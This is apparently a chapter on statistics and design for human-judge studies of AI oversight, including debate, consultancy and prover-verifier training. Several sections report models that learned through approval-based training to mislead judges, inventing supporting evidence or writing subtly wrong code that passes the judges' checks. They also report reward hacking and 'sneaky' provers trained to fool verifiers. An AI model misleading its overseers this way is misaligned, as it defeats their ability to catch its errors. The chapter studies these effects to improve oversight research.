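No short formula gives the power of an experiment when judges, questions and methods all vary at once, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The experimenter writes down the assumed effect and variation, has a computer generate a simulated data set from them, and runs the planned analysis on it. After thousands of repetitions, the power is the share that gives a significant result in the right direction. The simulation requires the experimenter to choose the analysis before collecting any data.

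The assumptions are the weak point of a power simulation. For human ratings, Card and colleagues needed seven numbers, including how much raters and items vary and how much the effect varies across each. They had to estimate these from a few large data sets because published papers rarely report them. A pilot study can supply rough values, and it is wise to try several. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) simulated studies with 12 to 96 participants, in steps of 12, and with 20, 40 or 90 items. The number of judges needed is sometimes small. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which compared AI-simulated patients built with and without experts' written principles, ran 300 simulations and concluded that five judges would give 80% power.

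Most studies are probably too small. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 language-technology conference. The most common design used three ratings per item, and 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations with typical variation, an experiment with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

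Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. Card and colleagues gave the example of two systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 25 people has only about a 30% chance of a significant result, because at least 18 of the 25 (72%) must prefer that system. So every such study that finds a significant preference for it overestimates that preference by at least 7 points.

### What the published studies can support

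The table shows these calculations for three studies. The calculations assume a correlation of 0.05 within judges, half of which carries over between conditions, and rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The last column shows the smallest difference that each study had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Study | Judges | Verdicts per condition | Equivalent independent verdicts | Smallest detectable difference |
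|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, each task | 4 | 400 | about 115 | 18 points |
| Parrish, single-turn | 194 | about 4,400 | about 2,900 | 4 points |
| Wen, reading, wrong answers | 35 | about 100 | about 98 | 20 points |
| Wen, programming, wrong answers | 10 | about 100 | about 83 | 22 points |

Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task. They calculated the false-accept rate only on the about 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The figures in the table are for one judge per answer.

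Bowman and colleagues can support the claim that their assistant helped on the reading questions, where accuracy rose by 28 points. The 18-point gain on exam questions is at the limit of what their sample can support. Their claim that people with the assistant beat the model alone by about 10 points is less secure. All eight retained participants scored above 71% with the assistant, higher than the model's best result on either task. But four people per task are too few to show much about how judges vary in general, and the researchers chose whom to keep after seeing the scores.

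Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested that claim with 192 participants, which they had calculated would give them an 85% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations over the model. They chose questions that non-specialists would find difficult and that the model, an early GPT-4, answered correctly 75% of the time. They found no overall advantage for the oversight methods they tested.

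They also reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one turn of conversation with the assistant were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which would beat both the model alone and unaided people without any skill at checking. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. Settling the question would take an experiment that assigned conversation length at random, and more participants would not have been enough.

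In Wen's study, the false-accept rate rose by about 24 points on reading and 18 on programming. A study this size can detect the reading increase, but the programming increase is below the detectable difference, which fits its p-value of 0.049. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programmers, so the direction is probably right, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

### No significant difference

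A nonsignificant result can mean that two methods perform alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart. The confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, distinguishes these cases.

In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw arguments as well as quotations did about 2 or 3 points worse than those who saw only quotations. Under the assumptions in the table, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of 5 or 6 points to no change. They rule out a substantial benefit from those arguments under that time limit. With 100 verdicts per condition, the margin would have been about 13 points, and the same difference would not have ruled out a 10-point benefit.

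Anyone who wants to show that two methods are equally good should decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The study succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If both false-accept rates are really 30%, showing that they differ by less than 10 points takes about 360 independent verdicts on wrong answers per group. Showing that they differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,440, which the design effect of 1.95 raises to about 2,800. Including an equal number of verdicts on right answers, each group needs about 280 hours of judging.

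An overall average can also hide a real effect. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although there was no overall advantage. Only a quarter of the questions were of this kind, but they determine the false-accept rate.

### Order and exclusions

When every judge uses both methods, half should start with each. Parrish's judges gained about four points with practice, so a fixed order could have given the later method an advantage as large as the difference the study could detect. *Counterbalancing* the order cancels the average effect of practice, and adding each verdict's position in the session to the model removes more of the noise. Neither helps if one method changes how people use the next, as when someone who has just read misleading arguments distrusts everything that follows. Comparing only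 the first method each judge used is a useful check, though it discards half the data.

The experimenter should write down the rules for excluding people and questions before seeing any results, including how to handle unfinished sessions and blank answers. Parrish and colleagues had a numerical rule for failed catch trials, which leaves little room for choice. But they removed some ambiguous questions after the writers had finished, which reduced the average from 14.2 to 13.3 questions per story. They identified these questions from QuALITY's own records, so the judges' scores did not influence the choice.

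Even an exclusion rule fixed in advance can distort a comparison if it removes more people from one group than another. If one method is tedious, more of its judges may fail the catch trials, and those who remain will be unusually diligent. Papers should therefore report how many people each group lost and give the results with everyone included.

Experimenters also need to set the number of judges in advance. An experimenter who tests the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the difference is significant has about a 14% chance of a false finding instead of 5%.

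### Errors in the gold labels

If 5% of the gold labels in a two-option task are wrong, a perfect judge will score 95%. A judge who is right 85% of the time will score about 81.5%, and every difference between methods will shrink by a tenth. The study needs about 23% more verdicts to make up for this.

Wrong labels distort the false-accept rate far more when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the gold labels are wrong for 3% of each group. The labels will mark 124 answers as wrong, of which 27 are really right. A judge who accepts 10% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones will accept about 35 of the 124. The measured false-accept rate will be 29%, nearly three times the true rate. Before publishing the figure, the experimenter should have experts recheck every answer marked wrong that the judges accepted. To avoid favouring the judges, the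 experts should also recheck a sample of the other answers without knowing the judges' verdicts.

The source of the labels affects the direction of the error. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34 per problem. A program with a fault that the tests miss would count as correct, and a judge who rejected it because of that fault would be scored as making a false reject.

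### When an AI checker saves human labels

Gold labels are expensive, so researchers may want an AI to check most answers and people to check only a few. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) worked out when this saves human effort in estimating how often an AI is right.

If a checker accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and it accepts a share q of all answers, the AI's true accuracy is:

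accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a checker with s = 90% and f = 30% accepts 66% of answers, the estimated accuracy is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. But people have to estimate s and f by labelling some answers themselves. Any error in those estimates carries over to the result, and dividing by s − f magnifies it. Running the checker on more answers doesn't remove this error.

With these figures, estimating the accuracy with the checker's help takes about 1.5 times as many human labels as checking a random sample without it. If f were 20%, the two approaches would need about the same number, and if f were 10%, the checker would save about 40% of the labels.

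Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The checker saved labels in only six of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. A checker's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. GPT-5.5 judged the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 89% accuracy and reduced the labels needed by a factor of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken four times as many labels. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a checker could reach about 81% accuracy by accepting every answer.

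Running the checker also costs money. For the six successful pairs, the price per human label needed to break even ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, which is 16 seconds to 65 minutes of human time at $20 an hour.

Even these savings are optimistic. Choi and colleagues used answer keys to simulate the human audits, and assumed that collecting the ideal numbers of right and wrong answers took no work. To find 100 wrong answers from a model that is right 81% of the time, people would have to check more than 500 answers.

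Sorting the answers by the AI's stated confidence was more dependable. Choi and colleagues sampled from each confidence level in proportion to its size, so the method worked even though the models were overconfident. With 200 human labels, it reduced the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy from about 2.8 points for a simple random sample to 2.5, roughly the same improvement as having nearly 30% more labels. Taking equal numbers from each level raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few levels.

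If an AI checker supplies the gold labels for a study of human judges, a wrong answer that fools the judges may fool the checker too, and the study would then count the false accept as a correct verdict. It is safer to use the checker to find likely errors, which people then confirm. Even then, the experimenter should add some wrong answers that the checker missed, or the study will include only errors that an AI can spot.

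## Testing judges on answers trained to win approval

A false-accept rate depends on both the judges and the wrong answers they saw. When an AI learns from people's ratings, it earns more reward for a wrong answer that raters approve than for one they reject. Training can therefore produce new wrong answers whose flaws raters tend to miss, and an accuracy-time curve measured on earlier answers may greatly overstate how accurately judges would assess the new ones.

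Suppose judges approve an answer unless they find a flaw, and that within three minutes they catch 80% of quick-to-find flaws and 20% of slow ones. If 70% of wrong answers have a quick flaw and 30% a slow one, the false-accept rate at three minutes is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 38%. Now suppose training rewards approval until only 20% of wrong answers have a quick flaw and the rest have a slow one. The rate at three minutes rises to 68%, although the judges' skill and effort haven't changed. If they find each kind of flaw at a constant rate, they need about ten minutes to get back to 38%, more than three times as long, because training changed the AI's answers.

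### Before and after training

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect by having people judge models' answers from before and after such training.

The reading task used QuALITY questions with two options. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The training signal came from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person would rate an answer. One version of the reward model imitated verdicts on story questions from the study by Khan and colleagues, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies.

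For programming, Wen and colleagues had no large set of human verdicts to imitate. In a pilot, judges mostly checked a program by running a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its problem's official tests. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the judges themselves and 0.49 between the verdicts and actual correctness.

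Both answering models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Judges did not know which version of a model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. Readers had three minutes with the argument and the whole story, and programmers had ten minutes, during which they could write and run tests. An answer counted as approved if the judge stated more than 50% confidence that it was right.

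| Before → after training | Reading, reward from story verdicts | Reading, reward from chatbot votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-accept rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judging minutes per wrong answer caught | 5.1 → 8.6 | 5.6 → 10.1 | 12.8 → 17.9 |

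The models hardly became more accurate. The last row is the average judging time divided by the share of wrong answers that judges caught, which assumes that wrong answers took as long to judge as right ones.

The false-accept rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise the two rates would come from different questions, and a version that had stopped making easy mistakes would look more misleading simply because its hard ones remained. The restriction works especially well for reading, where each question has two options. Both versions must have defended the same wrong answer, so only the argument differed. In programming, two wrong programs for the same problem can have quite different faults, so the comparison mixes persuasiveness with the kind of bug. In both tasks, the rate may differ for mistakes that only one version made.

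The paper's main measures do not include a false-reject rate, so it is hard to tell whether judges became more lenient or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rough calculations suggest that judges in the first reading setup did lose some of this ability. If half of the answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in false accepts would by itself have raised approval by 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, so judges must have become about 12 points less likely to approve right answers. The share of wrong verdicts also implies that they rejected more right answers, though by about 7 points. For the second reading setup, the same two calculations disagree on whether judges rejected more or fewer right answers.

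### Same effort, more mistakes

Wen and colleagues found no drop in effort that could explain the judges' additional mistakes. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after the training. Programmers spent an average of 540 seconds on programs from before the training and 558 seconds on those from after it, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the later programs.

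These times are close to the limits (600 seconds for programs), so they cannot show how much longer the judges would have needed. Measuring the new checking cost requires raising the limit until judges stop before it runs out.

The judges' comments suggest why the same effort achieved less. On reading questions, the trained model was better at selecting or inventing evidence that seemed to support its answer. Its arguments were more consistent, and their gaps were harder to notice. On programming problems, its wrong programs often passed the judges' own tests. They were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first. The quick checks that had worked on ordinary answers no longer worked, as in the invented example with quick and slow flaws. Judges also became more confident in their false accepts, and on reading questions more of them said they were 100% sure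 that a wrong answer was right.

As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The false-accept rate rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. On the reading questions, this was partly because the model's arguments were unconvincing, so many judges chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection.

### What the models could read

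In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that major bugs in the training may explain much of this result. They had planned to build on Wen's code, and noticed that the models they trained with it chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code shortened each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before the answering model saw it. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened texts, and it judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the vast majority of questions. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the story.

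| Who | Story text available | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model, during training | 482 tokens | does not apply |
| Reward models | none | does not apply |
| Khan's judges, whose verdicts trained one reward model | none, but a program had checked the quotations against the story | none |
| Wen's judges | the whole story | 3 minutes |
| Readers who set the gold labels | the whole story | none |

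A model trained to win approval usually cannot work out the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it anyway, so the model can earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setup with chatbot votes. They used a model that could take in a whole story, gave the full text to both the answering model and the reward model, and had the answering model reason in writing before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%. They no longer saw *reward hacking*, here meaning that the reward rises while accuracy falls.

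In another test, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but shortened the texts again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy was much lower, but reward hacking still did not appear. The missing text alone cannot explain the original pattern, so the older model or the lack of a reasoning step must have contributed.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so they do not know how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. That rate can rise even as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose the rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in Wen's study. Of every 100 answers, 51 were wrong before training and 28 afterwards, so judges would have accepted about 24 wrong answers before and about 20 after. People who used the answers would be slightly better off, although judges would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

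They did not rerun the programming task either. The code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a smaller defect, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such defects accounted for most of the effect there.

### Does hiding the story imitate a hurried rater?

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. Real raters cannot check a long text in the time they have, and a reward model without the text simulates that limit, much as hidden-text debate studies do. They added that popular training software shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

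Hiding the text is a poor substitute for limiting time, for the same reasons as in experiments with people. A rater who has the story and three minutes can search for a quotation and find that it is not there, so a model that invents quotations will sometimes lose reward. A reward model without the story cannot penalise invented quotations. The human verdicts behind this reward model also came from people who had unlimited time and could see which quotations were genuine, rather than from hurried raters.

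Even a perfect imitation of a hurried rater would not justify shortening the text for the answering model, because the rater's deadline does not stop the model from reading the whole story. A model that has read the story can earn approval by answering correctly.

The setup is a better model of raters who never open the source, or of a company that trains on shortened documents to save money. Both cases are worth studying, provided the paper describes the setup as a model of them.

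The human measurements hold despite the dispute. The judges approved many more wrong answers from the models after the training than before it, in about the same time and without knowing which version they were judging. The 65%, 70% and 48% are false-accept rates for 35 readers and 10 programmers on the output of particular small models. They do not estimate how standard training with human feedback affects judges, and they are not a sound basis for predicting error rates for another system.

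### Training solutions to be easy to check

Training can also make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models against each other on school mathematics problems. The larger model, the *prover*, wrote worked solutions, and the smaller one, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was right. In the main experiment, the verifier's training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

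For each problem, the prover was randomly assigned one of two roles. In both roles, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier found convincing, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions and began the next round.

The researchers tested the effect on people by giving 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the prover and did not learn whether their verdicts were correct. They were paid for completing the work, regardless of accuracy, and worked at most four hours each to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers excluded four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance. The study collected 15,983 verdicts, representing at most about 200 hours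 of timed judging.

A prover trained only to reach the right final answer solved the most problems in the comparison, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and judges checked them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that judges made nearly twice as many errors. A model can therefore become harder to check without any incentive to mislead, so a control trained for correctness, like the one Wen and colleagues used, is less neutral than it seems.

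The scoring may exaggerate this effect. The researchers instructed contractors to judge the whole solution, but sorted solutions into right and wrong by the final answer. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a garbled solution with the right final answer would apparently have been counted as mistaken.

With the helpful prover, judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems, though fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

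The evidence that the sneaky solutions fooled people is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on them fell during training, but the data come from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute time limit. The judges saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed because of learning or fatigue. Learning should have made the judges better at the later rounds, so it cannot explain the decline, but either fatigue or subtler errors in the solutions could. Showing solutions from every round in random order would have distinguished between these two explanations.

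The same pilot included a version closer to Wen's training, in which the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Human accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. This is poor evidence that such training is harmless, because the pilot had ten judges, used a fixed order and did not include answers from before the training for comparison.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another turned the solution into something easy to check. In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposed such a "translator", trained separately from the solver. The translator is meant to produce outputs that less capable systems can check. It would help human supervisors only if they made fewer errors or took less time per verdict.

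### Adding an optimised-answer arm

An experimenter can measure how much of a checking cost depends on the source of the answers by including a group of answers from a model trained to win approval. The procedure below works for reading, coding or document tasks with known right answers.

1. **Collect answers to the same questions from at least three sources.** These are the starting model, a version trained on approval, and a version trained on correctness. Planted errors don't replace the approval-trained version. In Wen's study, a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their approval-trained model. The same could be true of human judges.

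2. **Build the training reward from judgments made under the conditions of the test.** If the study concerns raters with three minutes and the source text, the reward model should learn from such raters and have access to that text. Report how well the reward agrees with the judges' verdicts and how well the judges agree with one another, as Wen and colleagues did for programming. Without this comparison, readers cannot tell whether the model learned to satisfy people or only the reward model.

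3. **Check that the answering model could have been right.** Before training, give a capable model or an untimed reader exactly the text that the answering model will see, and count how many questions they can answer from it. Afterwards, look at how often the model chooses each option. A model that picks B 98% of the time has probably not learned to read the story.

4. **Show the answers in random order within each session.** Every session should mix all the sources, and judges should not know which one an answer came from.

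5. **Use several time budgets, including one that most judges don't exhaust.** The main result is then a separate accuracy-time curve for each source, and the distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the extra checking time. In the invented example, that would be the seven minutes between three and ten.

6. **Report both error rates, effort and the model's own accuracy.** Give the false-accept rate on questions that all versions got wrong and on each version's full set of mistakes, along with the false-reject rate on right answers. Count "unsure" separately. For effort, report the time used and the logged activity. The model's accuracy shows whether people would receive more wrong answers overall or only more convincing ones.

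7. **Publish what each model and each group of people could see.** A table with one row for the answering model, one for the reward model, one for the judges and one for the people who set the gold labels is enough. It should give the number of tokens each model received, whether the software cut the text, and which tools were available. The people who supplied verdicts for the reward model need their own row if they worked under different conditions from the test judges.

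The arm is hard to run because the versions have few wrong answers in common. Wen and colleagues had only about 100 per setup, even though they deliberately balanced right and wrong answers. One way to get more is to have the models answer a large pool of questions first, find the shared mistakes with the answer key, and give judges all of them along with an equal number of shared right answers. This takes more computing time but no more judging time per verdict. The proportion of wrong answers should then be the same for every source.

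Approval-trained answers also go out of date. If an organisation responds to a high false-accept rate by giving its raters ten minutes and then trains the next model on their ratings, that model will earn more reward for errors that raters still miss after ten minutes of checking. The experimenter would have to train another version on the new ratings and measure the curve again.

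## Comparing oversight methods at equal human cost

If judges who watch a debate are right more often than judges who work alone, this could be because a debate uses more people. The debaters might have raised accuracy as much by checking the answer themselves.

A fair comparison counts all the person-hours a method uses per verdict, including the debaters' time. The experimenter then uses the same number of hours in the best available way without the method, and the method has to beat that result.

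### Seventy minutes, spent three ways

Suppose two people debate a question about a long story while a third person judges them, and that each debater spends 30 minutes and the judge spends 10. The verdict then takes 70 minutes of human time.

The same 70 minutes is enough for seven people to judge alone for 10 minutes each. If each is right 60% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are independent, a majority of the seven is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, so the extra hour does not improve accuracy.

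Real judges fall somewhere between. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, where the wrong option is tempting. Their average is still 60%. A majority of seven is right 97% of the time on the first half and 29% on the second, or 63% overall. Voting favors whichever answer most people already choose, so it lowers accuracy on the tempting questions. Pooling also hardly helped Bowman's unaided readers on QuALITY.

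The third option is to give one judge all 70 minutes. At about 20 minutes a reading, this judge could read the story twice and still have half an hour to think. QuALITY's unhurried readers were right about 91% of the time, so a debate that brought its judge to 80% accuracy would do worse than having someone read the story.

In a time-limited design, this option removes the difficulty the experiment was built to study, because the judge was weak only for lack of time. Human debate is then of little use on tasks this small. The experimenter can still use it to learn about larger tasks, but has to argue separately that the time limit resembles a shortage that 70 minutes could not fix.

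In a hidden-information design, judges cannot read the hidden material. A majority vote of seven judges, each as accurate as Khan's were without help, might reach 71%, while single judges reached 88% with debate. Researchers therefore compare debate with other kinds of help, usually consultancy. They should also state how long the hidden material would take to read in the situation they have in mind. If it would take 20 minutes, giving judges the story uses the least human time of any form of oversight.

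### Human debaters and human consultants

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared debate with consultancy, using people in every role. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The questions came from QuALITY's HARD subset, limited to those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Judges saw the question and two options but not the story.

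The judge began by stating how likely each option was. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then everyone took turns until the judge decided to stop. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice the space.

The researchers also penalized judges for prolonging the session. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who was 90% sure gained by continuing only if one more round would raise that to about 92%. Scores determined leaderboard rankings, but pay was hourly.

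The researchers ran the same test with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, as the debater or consultant. The judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters from the experts per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
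| Newly quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Characters from the experts per session | about 3,560 | about 4,020 | about 4,510 | about 3,890 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The characters per session are the average rounds multiplied by the average characters per round.

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). The difference was barely significant after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.049). Consultancy sessions began in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable.

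Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

A judge who gives each option 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Only judges in the human debate group did better than that on average. The penalty for extra rounds explains little of this, since it was only about 0.2 points in a four-round session. Judges in the other three groups were often right, but their confident mistakes lost them almost all the points they had gained.

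### Rounds, characters and minutes

Michael and colleagues described debates as 68% as long as consultancies, measured in rounds. Debates had more text per round, so the experts' writing per session was about 89% as long as in consultancies. At 250 words a minute, the judge of a debate would save about 20 seconds of reading. Judges commented in every round, so fewer rounds also meant less writing for them.

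The efficiency comparison used rounds and characters rather than minutes, so person-hours have to be estimated. A debate requires two people who know the story, while a consultancy requires only one. Two or three people read each story and then argued several questions about it, which spread the reading time across sessions. With about 2.9 human debates per story, two readers at 20 minutes each add a combined 14 minutes per debate. With 1.9 human consultancies per story, one reader adds 11 minutes per consultancy. Debaters wrote slightly less and read slightly more, so the two methods probably used similar amounts of human time, and debate was more accurate.

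Neither method does as well as a judge who reads the story. QuALITY's untimed readers were right about 89% of the time on HARD questions, compared with 84% for judges of human debates, and needed no debaters. However, the researchers used skilled people to stand in for future AI systems, whose hours would not count as human time. A study like this should therefore report total human time both with the debaters' hours, to show how much the experiment used, and without them, to estimate how much the method would need once an AI did the arguing.

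### When an AI does the arguing

If AI systems replace the debaters in the invented case, human time falls from 70 minutes to the judge's 10, and the remaining running cost is computing. The unaided alternative also becomes weaker, because 10 minutes is enough for only one judgment, at 60% accuracy, instead of seven. AI debate therefore needs to improve accuracy much less to be worthwhile.

People still have to write and test the prompts, find sources and check that the software marks quotations correctly. These hours belong with the one-off costs.

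AI debate can also give the judge more to read. In Michael and colleagues' study, AI debates lasted more rounds than human ones and gave the judge about 27% more text, with far fewer useful quotations. About 35% of what the AI debaters quoted had already appeared in the debate. AI debate did no better than AI consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are much better at arguing.

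Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a subject where people already held firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream opinions about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. These judges marked claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. They then went through three rounds with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant. The judges commented in each round and marked the claims again at the end. The AI could cite sources, but the judges could not open them.

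| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| First answer right | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Final answer right | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Final answer right, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Final answer right, sceptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| Average time per session | about 11 minutes | about 11 minutes |

Sessions took about as long under both methods, and each method used about 82 hours of judging, so the comparison is close to equal in human time. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points, while under consultancy judges' final answers were slightly less accurate than their first ones. Debate's advantage was large among mainstream judges but not statistically significant among sceptics (p = 0.2).

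A serious weakness of the comparison is that the debate judges were a selected group. All 68 participants judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only about 2 points better, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may learn more from an argument. Some of the 10-point gap could come from this selection.

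The study also lacked a comparison condition that used the same 11 minutes of human time without an AI. If a first answer takes one minute, one debate session takes as much human time as 11 first answers. A majority of 11 people who are each right 63.2% of the time would be right 82% of the time if their errors were independent. Their errors would not be independent here, because the judges were chosen for shared beliefs, and a vote among people who all distrust vaccines would repeat their common mistakes. The study's data might show how much pooling helps, since its 896 sessions would give about seven first answers for each of the 121 claims if the sessions covered them all.

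To recruit participants, Rahman and colleagues also screened 650 people with a survey that took a median of 9.5 minutes, or roughly 100 hours in total. Spread over the 896 sessions, this adds about 7 minutes to each, raising the time per session from 11 minutes to about 18.

### What the consultant argues for

The result for consultancy depends on the rule that the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Across the groups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant argued for the right answer in a share h of sessions, accuracy would be 84h + 37(1 − h) percent, which exceeds debate's 70% once h is above about 0.7.

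The estimate assumes that judges would trust the consultant equally whatever its record, but it still shows that a different baseline could easily reverse the ranking. If GPT-4o had been allowed to choose which answer to defend, it might well have argued for the right one more than 70% of the time on these claims.

Researchers disagree about whether it is fairer to assign the consultant an answer or let it choose one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes the baseline artificially weak, and uses *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects that a method can then look good only because current models are mostly honest. Judges who simply believed whatever a strong model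 chose to argue would be highly accurate without providing any oversight. In a quick test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model from late 2024, chose the right side over 90% of the time on school mathematics problems.

They propose to measure how much a method rewards an AI for being right:

agent score difference = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

The difference is ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true answer, and p₂ is the probability when it argues for the false one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A difference of zero means that the AI does as well by lying as by being honest.

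If we use the share of judges who sided with the AI as a rough substitute for those probabilities, Rahman's consultancy scores about 0.29 and debate about 0.85. The measure needs no assumption about how often the AI is honest, so it is a useful addition to accuracy. But it doesn't include human time, so it has to be reported alongside person-hours. It also relies on models that argue convincingly for false answers when told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' own experiment was small, with 100 school mathematics questions, and used a model as judge.

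### Whether one critique is enough

Judges spend part of their time reading, so a method that leads to the same verdicts with less argument to read saves money. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how much of a debate a judge needs, using language models in every role. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. The same model, as critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was right.

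The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, as the false-accept rate in those three pairings fell by 7 to 10 points while the false-reject rate hardly changed.

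Judges who saw only the opening positions, with a single message from the critic, agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. On the programming problems, the researchers also matched the amount of computation by adding a second independent consultant, but this did not close the gap with debate. The second consultant added advocacy but did not check anything.

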